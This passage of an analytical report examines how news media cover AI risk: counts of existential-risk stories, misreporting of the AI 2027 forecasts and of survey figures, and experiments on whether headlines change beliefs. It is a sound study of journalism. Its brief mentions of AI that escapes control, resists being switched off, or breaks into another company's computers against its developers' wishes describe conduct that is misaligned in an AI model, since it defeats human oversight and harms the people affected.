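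That is good advice, and reporters could ask the same questions of companies that make extravagant promises. But the answers can't show that a warning is wrong. The fear also extends beyond these movements, since AI Impacts found it even among researchers who had barely thought about the subject.

Her readership figures show that editors have a motive to print alarming stories, but they don't measure how often editors do so. For that she relies on a study of British headlines from early 2023, in which only 13% were about positive uses of AI. The other 87% can't all have been about doom, though. Some may have been neutral, or about students cheating on their essays.

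### The case that coverage follows the industry

In *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, Nielsen, writing as director of the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism, argues that industry sources lead AI coverage overall and that reporters often take their claims at face value. He says most research on AI news supports this complaint. He accepts that killer-robot stories exist, citing Weiss-Blatt's work on them, and thinks British headlines in the first months of ChatGPT may have come closer to what she describes.

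His main evidence is from before ChatGPT. In 2018 a team at the institute led by J. Scott Brennen found that nearly 60% of British news articles about AI were tied to an industry product, initiative or announcement. Of the articles' sources, 33% came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities. The team also thought the articles tended to present AI as able to solve nearly any problem. In Canada, researchers found that newspapers treated AI more as business news than as science and included very few critical voices. Saba Rebecca Brause and her colleagues reviewed 30 published studies and found that most reported "largely positive evaluations and economic framing".

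*Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) points to one reason this might happen. News organisations depend on companies and public bodies for leads and information, which gives public relations departments a chance to influence what they cover. A company that launches a chatbot can offer a reporter a date, a demonstration and an executive to quote. Reporters get no such help with a slow shift of power from workers to the owners of AI, because it has no launch date or press office.

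Timnit Gebru, a former co-lead of Google's ethical AI team, also accuses the news of exaggerating, but about what AI can do rather than how dangerous it is. Nielsen quotes her complaint that news organisations build up AI in every boom without checking what they wrote in the last one. Her complaint supports his argument more than Weiss-Blatt's.

The 60% figure doesn't show whether coverage was favorable, because a reporter can write a scathing article about a product launch. Industry sources can also be alarming. If the head of an AI company warns that AI could kill everyone, and a story simply repeats the warning, Weiss-Blatt's and Nielsen's criticisms would both apply, because the story is both alarming and industry-led.

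### Three American newspapers before ChatGPT

Vicsek and colleagues published their study in 2026, but it covers articles from 1 July 2021 to 30 June 2022. They included every news article from the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal that had AI as a main subject and discussed it in the title or first paragraph, 208 in all. Three graduate students recorded which costs and benefits each article mentioned, whether it stressed the costs or the benefits more, and whom it quoted.

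Benefits dominated in 46% of the articles and costs in 37%. In the Wall Street Journal, 58% of articles stressed benefits, compared with 38% in the New York Times and 29% in the Washington Post.

The choice of sources mattered even more:

| Who the article quoted | Articles | Stressed benefits | Stressed costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only people with a stake in the AI product | 52 | 71% | 21% |
| People with a stake and others | 115 | 46% | 32% |
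| Nobody with a stake | 41 | 12% | 71% |

This fits Nielsen's account well. We can't tell how much of the difference the sources caused, because a reporter who already plans a positive article about a new product may see no need to call a critic. People with a stake also included university researchers describing their own inventions, so commercial pressure isn't the whole explanation.

But more than half of the articles in these newspapers mentioned AI's shortcomings, so "uncritical" is too strong a word for them. Most articles contained neither extravagant promises about AI nor disappointment that it had fallen short of them, though disappointment was more common than the promises. In one opinion piece, Gebru and Margaret Mitchell told the media to stop "falling for the bedazzlement of seemingly magical AI systems". Vicsek and colleagues conclude that AI was not in a period of hype in these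 newspapers that year.

The articles rarely discussed long-term dangers. Only a few mentioned a threat to humanity's existence. The terms "superintelligence" and "artificial general intelligence" were almost absent, and usually appeared when someone was criticising the ideas as unrealistic. About 9% of articles raised either unforeseen risks or AI as a "run-away train", which is the closest the coding came to loss of control. Five of the 208 articles mentioned mass unemployment.

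With hindsight, this is some of the best evidence for Klein and Roose's view. ChatGPT came out five months after the last of these articles. Over the previous year, readers of three leading newspapers had mainly read about what AI did at the time and where it fell short, and nine in ten articles were mostly about the present. Vicsek and colleagues argue that such coverage can lead readers to assume the future will be much the same, even if no article says so.

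But reporters who called the systems of 2021 clunky weren't wrong. Failing to predict ChatGPT is also different from playing down a known danger. In most articles that compared the present with the future, the writer expected AI to improve in at least some respects.

*Less hype, more drama*, a University of Manchester study by João Magalhães and Rik Smit, covers AI reporting in the New York Times, the Dutch De Volkskrant and the Brazilian Folha de S.Paulo from June 2020 to September 2023, before and after ChatGPT's release. They found that all three newspapers often treated AI's impact as unavoidable but its direction as uncertain, and commonly compared AI with nuclear weapons or climate change.

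Magalhães says this challenges the claim that journalists have systematically hyped AI. He still blames them for serving the interests of large technology companies, because a technology that looks inevitable is hard to refuse. He thinks newspapers should have given more space to people who want to resist how companies are developing and releasing AI. The university's summary describes themes but doesn't include the number of articles that contained them, so it can't show whether comparisons with nuclear weapons were frequent enough to count as panic. It does show that frightening language and an industry-friendly message can appear in the same coverage.

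### The 27-country count

Allaham and colleagues worked on a much larger scale. They searched a database of online news for 41 AI-related terms, kept only articles from national outlets, and tried to download the text of each one. Paywalls and dead links blocked about three-quarters of the articles. That left 42,853 in English from January 2022 to October 2024, 43% of them from the United States.

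GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, then listed every harm or risk from AI that each article described. It found at least one in 38% of the articles (16,312). The other 62% mentioned none, which is hard to reconcile with the complaint from people in the technology industry that coverage is relentlessly negative. That share is high partly because the search terms included "virtual reality" and "driverless car" as well as "artificial intelligence".

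GPT-4o also sorted the harms into categories. These are the six that the researchers reported in full, with the share of the 16,312 articles that mentioned each:

| Category | Share of articles | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Societal | 50.6% | Lost jobs, deception, election interference |
| Legal and rights-related | 32.9% | Privacy, discrimination, copyright |
| Cognitive | 14.2% | Over-reliance on AI, mental health |
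| Content safety | 8.3% | Sexual deepfakes, hate speech |
| Existential | 7.2% | Extinction, loss of control, misaligned AI |
| Environmental | 1.9% | Energy and water use |

Existential risks came fifth of the six categories that GPT-4o could identify reliably. The researchers dropped six others. By number of separate harms, existential risks came ninth of all twelve categories, with about 3.5% of the total.

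The 7.2% is a share of only the articles that mentioned a harm. Existential risks appeared in just under 3% of all the AI articles the team could read.

GPT-4o recognised existential risks better than most other categories of harm, but it overcounted them. The researchers tested it on 1,060 harms that two of them had sorted by hand. Going by their reported accuracy figures, it found 36 of the 38 existential risks but also gave that label to 12 harms that belonged elsewhere. If it made the same mistakes throughout, the true share of articles would be closer to 6% than 7%. Some of these errors may be due to the instructions printed in the paper, which define this category as unequal access to AI, apparently because someone pasted in another category's description. The model may therefore have had to rely on the name "existential threats" alone.

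Existential risk is still a "small but not entirely insignificant" part of the coverage, according to Allaham and colleagues, who think journalists were more concerned with present harms than with public figures' warnings about superintelligence.

Their result counts against Weiss-Blatt if she means that doom dominated AI news in general. But most of her examples come from the first half of 2023, and the study combines almost three years into one figure, which could easily hide a burst of frightening stories that spring. The study also gives a magazine cover the same weight as one sentence near the end of a business report, although far more people will remember the cover.

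### Differences by country and politics

The same three researchers looked more closely at six countries in Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*. This study used the same news database, search terms and months as the other one, so it isn't independent confirmation. The main difference is that GPT-4o sorted the harms into seven categories from the MIT AI Risk Repository, which combines 56 earlier lists of AI risks. It agreed well with the researchers' own sorting of 300 harms. The sample had 12,385 articles that mentioned a harm. These are the four most common categories across the whole sample:

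| Country | Articles | Socioeconomic and environmental harms | Malicious use | Discrimination and toxic content | AI safety, failures and limitations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 7,983 | 37.4% | 31.1% | 20.2% | 20.1% |
| United Kingdom | 2,114 | 36.8% | 38.0% | 21.2% | 18.9% |
| India | 1,255 | 28.9% | 34.6% | 15.5% | 14.8% |
| Australia | 561 | 34.6% | 38.7% | 20.5% | 14.4% |
| Israel | 266 | 25.2% | 35.0% | 25.9% | 21.4% |
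| South Africa | 206 | 44.7% | 32.5% | 24.3% | 18.4% |

South African outlets gave the most attention to socioeconomic harms, while British, Indian, Australian and Israeli outlets gave the most to malicious use. The figures for Israel and South Africa are based on only a few hundred articles, mostly from a single outlet in each country, so they may reflect that outlet's coverage more than the country's.

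The last column covers more than losing control of AI. Its category includes AI that pursues its own goals and AI with dangerous abilities, but also AI that doesn't work well and AI whose decisions nobody can explain. A chatbot that gets a tax question wrong would count the same as one that resists being switched off. Allaham and colleagues give no separate figure for loss of control, so the column doesn't show how much these countries' newspapers write about it.

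The paper describes a political difference within that category in the United States. Right-leaning outlets concentrated on catastrophe, including AI that wipes out humanity or escapes control, while left-leaning ones wrote about unreliable systems, such as a chatbot whose safeguards are easy to break. The paper supports this with examples instead of counts, but the 27-country study found a similar difference, with 9.1% of articles from right-leaning outlets mentioning existential risks, compared with 6.8% from left-leaning ones.

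In that study, 23.1% of articles from right-leaning outlets in Australia and New Zealand mentioned existential risks, but the sample included very few articles from those outlets. The published percentages are consistent with a total of 13, three of which mentioned existential risks.

In 2026 polls, American liberals were more worried than conservatives about AI ending humanity, the reverse of the political gap in coverage. Either the coverage has changed since 2024 or readers' fears don't depend only on what their side's outlets print.

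For other risks, left- and right-leaning outlets can make opposite complaints that are counted under the same label. Malicious use appeared in 43.1% of articles from right-leaning American outlets and 36.2% from left-leaning ones, both above the national average. But the right-leaning articles described governments using AI to push a left-wing agenda, while the left-leaning ones described AI that spreads far-right conspiracy theories. Right-leaning outlets also mentioned discrimination and toxic content more often than left-leaning ones (36.1% against 24.9%). One of their examples was Google's Gemini depicting America's founding fathers as people of colour, while a left-leaning example was mortgage software that discriminated against applicants of colour. The higher percentage therefore doesn't show that the right worries more about the same kind of AI bias.

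### How the studies count concentrated power

None of these studies can say how often the news warns that AI will concentrate power.

The 27-country study came closest, with a category for the concentration of power and AI resources "among a few entities or governments". But GPT-4o was bad at recognising it. The published accuracy figures imply that it found only 6 of the 22 examples identified by hand, and wrongly added 8 others. The researchers therefore left the category out of their main results.

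The hand-sorted sample is small but more informative. Of its 1,060 entries, 22 were about concentrated power and another 15 were about governments using AI in authoritarian ways. That total of 37 is almost the same as the 38 about existential risk, so the news may well have mentioned the two dangers about equally often. This would match how the specialists in the Delphi study rated them. In the published results, however, existential risk has its own row, while authoritarian use is included in "societal risks" and concentrated power is missing.

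The six-country study counts concentrated power under socioeconomic and environmental harms, along with job losses, the devaluation of creative work, competition between AI developers, weak regulation and environmental damage. South Africa's 44.7% for that category could therefore consist almost entirely of articles about jobs. The study counts surveillance under malicious use, along with scams and cyberattacks.

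Vicsek and colleagues report a much higher figure. In the three newspapers they studied, 27% of articles raised "power, regulation and oversight concerns", the second most common type of drawback after AI's shortcomings. That category could include articles that only criticized an outdated law, so the share about concentrated power may be lower. The figure still suggests that newspapers wrote about who oversees AI long before they wrote much about extinction.

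### What share would be right

Suppose a newspaper prints 100 articles about harms from AI, and seven mention extinction or loss of control. To judge whether seven is too few, we need some idea of how many there should be, and the surveys suggest very different answers.

Seven is about right if newspapers should reflect what worries AI researchers most, since roughly 8% of the answers to O'Donovan and colleagues' open question concerned extinction or some loss of control. But a third of Americans in the ABC poll saw a high risk of extinction, so seven is far too few if newspapers should reflect their readers' fears.

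A third approach would base coverage on how much harm each danger could do and how likely it is. A 5% chance of extinction would mean hundreds of millions of deaths on average, and an editor who took that seriously might give it half of the newspaper's AI coverage. An editor who thought the chance was one in a million would see much less reason to mention it. People who disagree about the risk would therefore disagree about the right amount of coverage, and counting articles can't settle how large the risk is.

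The academic literature offers another comparison, which the six-country study makes for two risks. Malicious use ranked third of seven categories in the documents behind the MIT repository, appearing in 71% of them, and second in the news. Misinformation ranked last in those documents, at 46%, but was more prominent in the news. This shows that journalists and academics have different priorities, but not who is right, since academics who write about AI risk also have their own reasons for choosing subjects.

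Journalists can reply that their job is to report what happens. When a fraudster clones someone's voice, they can report on a victim, a police investigation and perhaps a trial. So far there have only been warnings about extinction, so even a reporter who takes the risk very seriously will give it less space. That is a fair defence of giving extinction a small share of coverage, but not of describing the warnings badly.

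How an article treats the danger therefore matters more than whether it mentions it. A long investigation of how a laboratory tests its systems counts as one article in the 7%, and a column that mentions extinction only to mock the idea could count as one too. A newspaper could raise its share by printing more columns that play the danger down.

### Which position the counts support

The counts best support Nielsen's position, at least for the years before ChatGPT. The British study, the review of 30 studies and the link between sources and tone all suggest that the AI industry had a lot of influence over the coverage. Evidence for later years is weaker. Vicsek and colleagues mention two studies that found more emphasis on risks after ChatGPT and one that still found mostly positive coverage. The two large counts by Allaham and colleagues don't record whom the articles quoted, so they can't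 show whether the industry still had as much influence.

Weiss-Blatt's position poorly describes AI news as a whole. But it may be right about popular headlines in 2023, when AI coverage was rising steeply. Even if only a small share of that coverage was about extinction, readers would have seen many more such stories than before.

Evidence from the months before ChatGPT gives some support to the claim by Klein, Roose and Newton, but nobody has tested it properly. To test it, researchers would have to record the dates that articles give for advanced AI and compare them with the forecasts available at the time, which none of these studies did.

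A new count would also need new categories. All of these articles are at least two years old, and most date from when AI mainly answered questions instead of carrying out long tasks by itself. If an AI agent broke into another company's computers against its developers' wishes, an article about it might fall under crime, security or safety in the 27-country scheme. The researchers dropped the group that includes security and safety, so a repeat of the study could miss the article unless it mentioned extinction or said that people had lost control.

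## How forecasts and survey results change when they are reported

In January 2026 the Guardian ran the headline "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". The expert was Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and lead author of *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI quickly overtakes people. The Independent covered the same news in *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’*. In *AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027*, published in the business magazine Inc, Sheridan (2026) wrote that Kokotajlo had "predicted the end of the world would happen in April 2027".

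In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), Kokotajlo and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project accused these outlets and others of "substantial errors". They were right about most of them, though the way they published their forecasts had made some of the errors easy to make.

### What AI 2027 predicted

The group published the scenario in April 2025, and one of its co-authors summarised it in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. In the scenario, AI agents become good enough at coding in 2027 to speed up AI research, and AI reaches superintelligence by early 2028. If that AI has the wrong goals, it could move against people as early as 2030. If engineers manage to align it, power ends up by default with fewer than a hundred technology oligarchs and members of the US executive branch. Neither Sheridan nor the Independent mentions this second ending,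 so their readers learned about the loss of control but not the concentration of power.

The team thought events would probably move more slowly than in the scenario. Kokotajlo's median for the decisive acceleration slipped from 2027 to 2028 while they were working on it. They kept 2027 because he still considered it the single most likely year and because it "would be annoying to change". Other members of the team had later medians, and the launch post suggests reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning faster than about four in five possibilities.

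In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Eli Lifland, another co-author, gave a further reason for choosing a specific year. He said a vague forecast is more likely to be true, but a detailed one gives people a definite hypothesis to examine, even if it is unlikely to come true.

On 31 December 2025 the group published a new forecasting model with later dates, and the January stories followed.

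### The errors the group alleges

The most serious complaint is that the Guardian, Inc and the Daily Mirror implied that the group had been confident about 2027. In the launch post, AI turns on people in only one of two endings, and in 2030 at the earliest. Sheridan, for example, opened by presenting this possibility as a firm prediction and moving it almost three years earlier.

The group also says that several outlets compared figures of different kinds by setting the old modal year, 2027, beside a date from the new model. According to the group, the Washington Post also compared 2027 with Kokotajlo's new median. Neither comparison measures how far he had changed his mind, because the two numbers would differ even if he hadn't changed it.

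The group's third complaint is that the Guardian, the Independent, the Washington Post and the Daily Mirror implied that dates based on Lifland's assumptions were Kokotajlo's view. The model's website lets visitors enter their own assumptions, but it opened with Lifland's until after the stories appeared. The year 2034 for superintelligence apparently came from his assumptions. Sheridan also wrote in Inc that "Kokotajlo forecasts superintelligence will land in 2034", although the group doesn't list Inc under this error.

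Those default dates weren't exactly Lifland's forecast either. The website set each of his assumptions to its median and ran the model once, which can give a different answer from the median of many runs. Suppose AI needs both better chips and better software, and each is equally likely to take one, three or eight years. The median for each is three years, so a single run with those settings gives three years. But the slower of the two determines when AI arrives, and five of the nine possible combinations include an eight, so the median of all the combinations is eight years.

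### How a delay can appear from nowhere

A made-up forecast shows what goes wrong when someone compares a mode with a median. Suppose Maria gives these chances that AI will fully automate coding:

| Year | Chance that it happens that year | Chance that it has happened by the end of that year |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 5% | 5% |
| 2027 | 20% | 25% |
| 2028 | 13% | 38% |
| 2029 | 9% | 47% |
| 2030 | 8% | 55% |
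| Later or never | 45%, with no single year above 7% | |

Her mode is 2027, because no other year has a higher chance. Her median is 2030, because the running total first passes 50% in that year. She thinks there is a 75% chance that it won't have happened by the end of 2027.

Maria publishes a story set in 2027. Nine months later she mentions that her median forecast is 2030. A reporter subtracts 2027 from 2030 and reports a three-year delay, although her forecast hasn't changed.

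The same subtraction can even get the direction wrong. If Maria had moved every figure one year earlier in the meantime, her new median would be 2029, and the reporter would announce a two-year delay although she now expected AI sooner.

Real forecasts of AI are often lopsided in this way, with likely years clustered in the near future and a long tail of later ones. In *AI Futures Model* (2025), the AI Futures Project's post announcing the model, Lifland gave full automation of coding a 10% chance by mid-2027, 50% by mid-2032 and 90% by 2085.

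### How far the forecasts really moved

To see how much Kokotajlo changed his mind, we need to compare his medians with each other. The group's rebuttal lists his and Lifland's medians for AI that can match or beat the best human experts at almost any kind of mental work, though some of the older entries are for roughly similar milestones.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
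|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 (December) | 2050 (July) |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |

The last row applies the shift of about one and a half years that the group announced that April.

If "2028" means the middle of that year, as the group assumes, Kokotajlo's median became about two and a half years later between April 2025 and January 2026, and Lifland's about three and a half years later. The Independent's "about a three-year delay" was close to correct, even if the reporter reached it by comparing the wrong figures. The 2034 date was much more misleading, because a reader who compared it with 2027 would think Kokotajlo had added seven years.

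The delay also looks small compared with the earlier change in Kokotajlo's forecast. The group infers from what he said in 2018 that his median then was around 2070. By the end of 2022, he had moved it more than forty years earlier.

The Independent also got the reason for the revision partly wrong. It explained the change by quoting Kokotajlo's remark that "things seem to be going somewhat slower" than in the scenario, but he wrote that in November, before the new model came out. In its announcement, the group attributes the model's later dates mainly to a better way of estimating how much AI speeds up AI research, and less to new evidence about progress.

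In April 2026, the forecasts moved the other way. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. They define this milestone as the point when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for the work. They changed their forecasts mainly because AI had improved at long coding tasks faster than they expected.

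gentic.news' *AI-2027 Authors Accelerate AGI Timelines, Citing Rapid Progress in Agentic Coding* covered the change, but it is a small specialist site. A web search for coverage of the April update turned up nothing from the outlets that had reported the delay. One search can't establish that they ignored it. If they did, someone who relied on them would still think that Kokotajlo was becoming steadily less worried about the near future, when more than half of the delay had disappeared within three months.

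### The journalists' side

The group concedes that the comparison was "tricky" because it hadn't reported its new mode or its old medians very prominently. It also says that these journalists weren't the only people who had trouble following the changes. It has since added a paragraph about uncertainty to the scenario's foreword and made Kokotajlo's assumptions the website's default.

Journalists also had good reason to report a delay of three years or more, because the announcement itself included the phrase "a roughly 3-5 year shift in our median for full coding automation". And since the group put a year in the title of its scenario, it could have expected people to take that year as its prediction.

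Some of the coverage was fairly careful. The Independent correctly called 2027 the "most likely year" and quoted Kokotajlo's statement that the group's timelines were already longer than that when it published. Capacity's *Former OpenAI researcher pushes back AGI timeline* was even better, describing the milestones as "plausibly within reach by 2027".

But shortening a story often removes its careful wording. In its bullet-point summary, The Independent wrote that the project "predicted" that AI could reach these milestones by 2027, without mentioning a most likely year. The full article's headline warning came from Fazl Barez, an Oxford researcher who is not part of the project and disagrees with its timeline. He said that AI could be the last technology humanity builds if nobody works out how to make it safe, but the headline leaves out that condition.

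People who know the subject well make similar mistakes. Rodriguez, introducing an interview with Kokotajlo for 80,000 Hours, gave Kokotajlo's median at publication as 2027 instead of 2028. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a critic of the scenario, responded to Kokotajlo's November post in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, where he wrote that Kokotajlo now agreed with him that AGI probably wouldn't arrive this decade. Kokotajlo had said "around 2030, lots of uncertainty though", which is closer to even odds than to agreement with Marcus.

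The group's members say they wrote to each publication and that only one replied, denying any error. The mix-up of modes and medians is forgivable, since the group had made the right figures hard to find. The claim that Kokotajlo had predicted the end of the world for April 2027 is much harder to excuse, because the launch post made clear that even he thought the scenario was probably too fast.

### When 5% of probability becomes 5% of people

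Survey results can change in similar ways. In AI Impacts' October 2023 survey, the median researcher gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe loss of power. Some people have retold this as about 5% of researchers seeing a high chance of extinction.

The median estimate of extinction risk doesn't show how many people think the risk is high. If 51 of 100 researchers answer 5% and the other 49 answer 90%, the median is 5%, the same as if all 100 had answered 5%.

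The retelling is far from the full results, in which 47% of those who answered the general extinction question put the chance at 10% or more. Whether 10% counts as "high" is a matter of opinion, though most people would consider a 10% risk of dying on a flight high.

### When a share of votes becomes a probability

In the third case, the error was in the source's own report. When the Forecasting Research Institute published the first results from its forecasting panel in late 2025, it wrote that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. In that scenario, AI outcompetes any human software engineer and finishes years of research in days or weeks.

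The 23% was a prediction about how other panelists would vote, not an estimate of that probability. The question described several scenarios and asked what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose each one as the closest match to reality.

Two people with different beliefs could both give that answer. Tom is sure that progress will be moderate, but expects 23% of the panel to be easily impressed and call it rapid. Nadia thinks progress will probably be rapid, but expects most of the panel to be hard to impress and only 23% to call it rapid. Reporting their answers as a 23% chance of rapid progress would misrepresent what both of them believe.

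The wording also hid the fact that the closest scenario may not be a good match. If AI outcompeted every software engineer but never wrote a prize-worthy novel, a panelist might still choose "rapid" over the alternatives.

Readers on the Effective Altruism Forum noticed the problem, and a blogger who writes as titotal published a full explanation. The institute thanked them and corrected both the report and its announcement, which now give the 23% as the share of panelists expected to choose the rapid scenario. But corrections don't reach every copy. An automated summary posted under the announcement still gave the figure as a 23% chance after the institute had corrected its own text.

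### Reading a reported timeline

These cases are known because someone noticed an error, so they can't show how often reports misstate forecasts. To find out, researchers would have to take a random sample of stories that cite a forecast and check each one against its source.

Some of these reporting errors exaggerated the danger and others played it down, so the cases also don't show that errors mostly go one way. Sheridan made Kokotajlo's forecast sound sooner and more certain than it was, while the 2034 date made it sound later. The retelling of the 5% made researchers look less worried than they are. In the institute's case, we can't tell which way the error went without knowing the probabilities its panelists would have given.

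To judge a reported timeline, a reader needs to know five things:

- **Who made the forecast.** It may be one person's view, a group's combined answer, or a model's output with somebody's assumptions.
- **What is supposed to happen.** Automated coding, AGI and superintelligence can be years apart, and none of them is the same as human extinction.
- **What kind of number it is.** A mode, a median and a single run of a model can all give different years, and any of them needs a range to show how unsure the forecaster is.
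- **When the forecaster made it, and what the same kind of number was before.** Otherwise, nobody can tell whether the forecast has moved.
- **What the forecast assumes.** For example, it may leave out wars, regulation or a deliberate slowdown.

A January story could have covered the first four in a couple of sentences by reporting that Kokotajlo's median forecast for AI as good as top experts had moved from 2028 to the end of 2030 since April, and that he remained very uncertain. The fifth would have been harder to cover, because Kokotajlo and his colleagues didn't acknowledge until August, in the group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), that they hadn't been clear about whether their forecasts allowed for governments slowing AI down. For their dates, they now assume that AI advances as fast as is technically feasible.

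## Does news coverage change what people believe about AI risk?

Alarming headlines about AI make people slightly more inclined to think that AI could cause a catastrophe, at least when researchers ask them right afterwards. The best evidence comes from experiments in 2024. It's much less clear whether months of such coverage have a lasting effect, even after September 2026, when a warning about human extinction became one of the biggest stories in the United States.

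Coverage could change how likely people think a catastrophe is, how important they consider the danger compared with other issues, or how soon they expect advanced AI. A reader of the January stories about Daniel Kokotajlo's delayed forecast might decide that superintelligence is further off but just as dangerous. Someone who sees AI in the news every day might start to rank it above immigration without thinking a catastrophe is any more likely. Most of the research on these effects is about how likely people think a catastrophe is, and very little is about when they expect advanced AI.

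### Why a correlation isn't enough

If a poll found that people who read a lot of news about AI were more afraid of extinction than people who read none, the news might have frightened them, or they might have read it because they were already worried. For example, someone might become worried after talking to a brother who writes software, and then start reading about AI. Something else, such as an interest in technology, might also lead people both to read about AI and to worry about it.

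Existing polls also can't establish cause. YouGov found that people who often used AI tools were much more likely than non-users to worry about AI ending humanity, but this doesn't show whether using the tools made them more worried. Statisticians can adjust for traits such as age and education, but only those the pollster measured.

Experiments avoid this problem by randomly assigning people to read different things, so a difference in their answers larger than chance would produce must come from what they read.

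### Five headlines

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports the largest experiments on AI risk and the news. Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran three experiments with 10,800 participants in all. They registered their hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to pick out flattering results later. The first experiment began on 1 February 2024 with 3,000 Americans, the second on 21 May with 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third on 13 June with 4,800 Americans. All participants came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and nobody took part twice.

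Each participant saw either five headlines with their opening lines or nothing. One group read about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, another about present harms such as bias and misinformation, and a third about AI's benefits. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the groups' reading would differ in topic, not in writing quality or sensationalism.

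Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. The article concentrates on three kinds of rating:

- **Capability** was how likely people thought it that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" the outcome.
- **Likelihood** was how likely they thought the outcome was within ten years.
- **Impact** was how significant it would be if it happened.

The table shows how much the extinction headlines changed average ratings. With 69 registered hypotheses, three or four would look statistically significant by luck even if the headlines did nothing. The last column therefore gives p-values adjusted for the number of tests, where a value below 0.05 usually counts as significant.

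| Rating | Experiment | Scale | Effect | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability, existential risks | First | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
| Capability, existential risks | Third | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| Capability, existential risks | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| Capability, immediate risks | First | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| Capability, immediate risks | Third | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
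| Capability, immediate risks | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood, immediate risks | Second | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood, immediate risks | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact, immediate risks | Second | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact, immediate risks | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

An effect of 0.28 on a five-point scale is equivalent to about one reader in four moving up one step while the rest did not change their answer. This change is small but real. It came from a minute or two of reading, and it appeared again in the third experiment.

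The safest reading of Hoes and Gilardi's study is that extinction headlines made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe. It doesn't quite show that the headlines made extinction seem more probable. The capability question mixes what AI will do with what it could do. Hoes and Gilardi concede that it may mix up different judgements, so they added separate ratings of likelihood and impact. The rating closest to a probability is the perceived likelihood of existential risks, but their article shows the groups' answers to it only in a chart and gives no estimate of the effect.

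### Whether talk of extinction distracts people

Hoes and Gilardi designed the experiments to test the common complaint that talk of extinction draws attention away from the harm AI already does. *Big bang, low bar*, an essay on how people argue about extreme risks, gives two examples from 2023. The editors of Nature urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". A week later, a Washington Post article quoted critics who thought that people worried about extinction were obsessed with one kind of catastrophe and ignored many others.

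The experiments give this complaint little support. One result fits it, a fall of 0.42 in the perceived impact of immediate harms in the second experiment, but that narrowly missed statistical significance. The third experiment, which had more participants, found a slight rise instead, so the fall was probably due to chance. Whatever they had read, participants also rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

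A LessWrong post about the study, *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, argues that worries about AI tend to go together, and that we should normally assume claims that one distracts from another are false. The first experiment fits this view, because the extinction headlines also raised people's ratings of how capable AI is of causing immediate harm. But the effect was weaker in the third experiment, so the study is better evidence that one worry doesn't reduce the other than that one increases the other.

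The critics can still reply that they were mainly concerned with how decision-makers set priorities, not with what ordinary readers feel. A study participant can rate every danger nine out of ten, but a minister with time for one AI bill this year has to choose among them, as does an editor with one front page. Headlines about extinction might leave readers' concern about biased software unchanged and still lead lawmakers to drop the bill that would have dealt with it. Testing that would require a study of lawmakers, editors or research funders. In the University of Zurich's announcement, Hoes claims only that discussion of long-term risks doesn't "automatically" come at the expense of attention to present ones.

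### What five headlines can't show

Participants rated the risks in the same survey in which they read the headlines, so the experiments can't show whether the effect lasted until the next day, or what happens when someone sees similar headlines every day for a year. The small effects might add up, or they might fade as people get used to the idea or read articles that argue the opposite.

By February 2024, even the group that was shown no headlines had lived through more than a year of ChatGPT, open letters and magazine covers about the end of humanity. The experiments therefore measured the effect of five more headlines on people who had probably already seen many. If most of the effect comes from the first few headlines a person sees, coverage in 2023 could have changed opinion far more than the five headlines did in these experiments.

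Outside the study, readers also choose what to read. A person who thinks AI doom is nonsense will scroll past a story that a paid participant has to look at. Presenting every story in the same New York Times style helped make the comparison fair, but it removed much of what critics of the coverage object to, such as Terminator imagery.

### An hour of argument

A study at Harvard looked at a much longer exposure. On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a talk there based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky. He spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13.

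For *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience before and after the event. They were also its speaker and moderator, though the survey was anonymous and they published the unflattering results along with the others. Of about 180 attendees, 129 answered the first survey and 113 the second, and the researchers could match 89 people across both.

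Those 89 people were already very worried. Before the talk, their mean estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power was 50.5%, assuming that AI companies went largely unimpeded. We would expect high estimates from people who chose to attend a talk about a book with that title.

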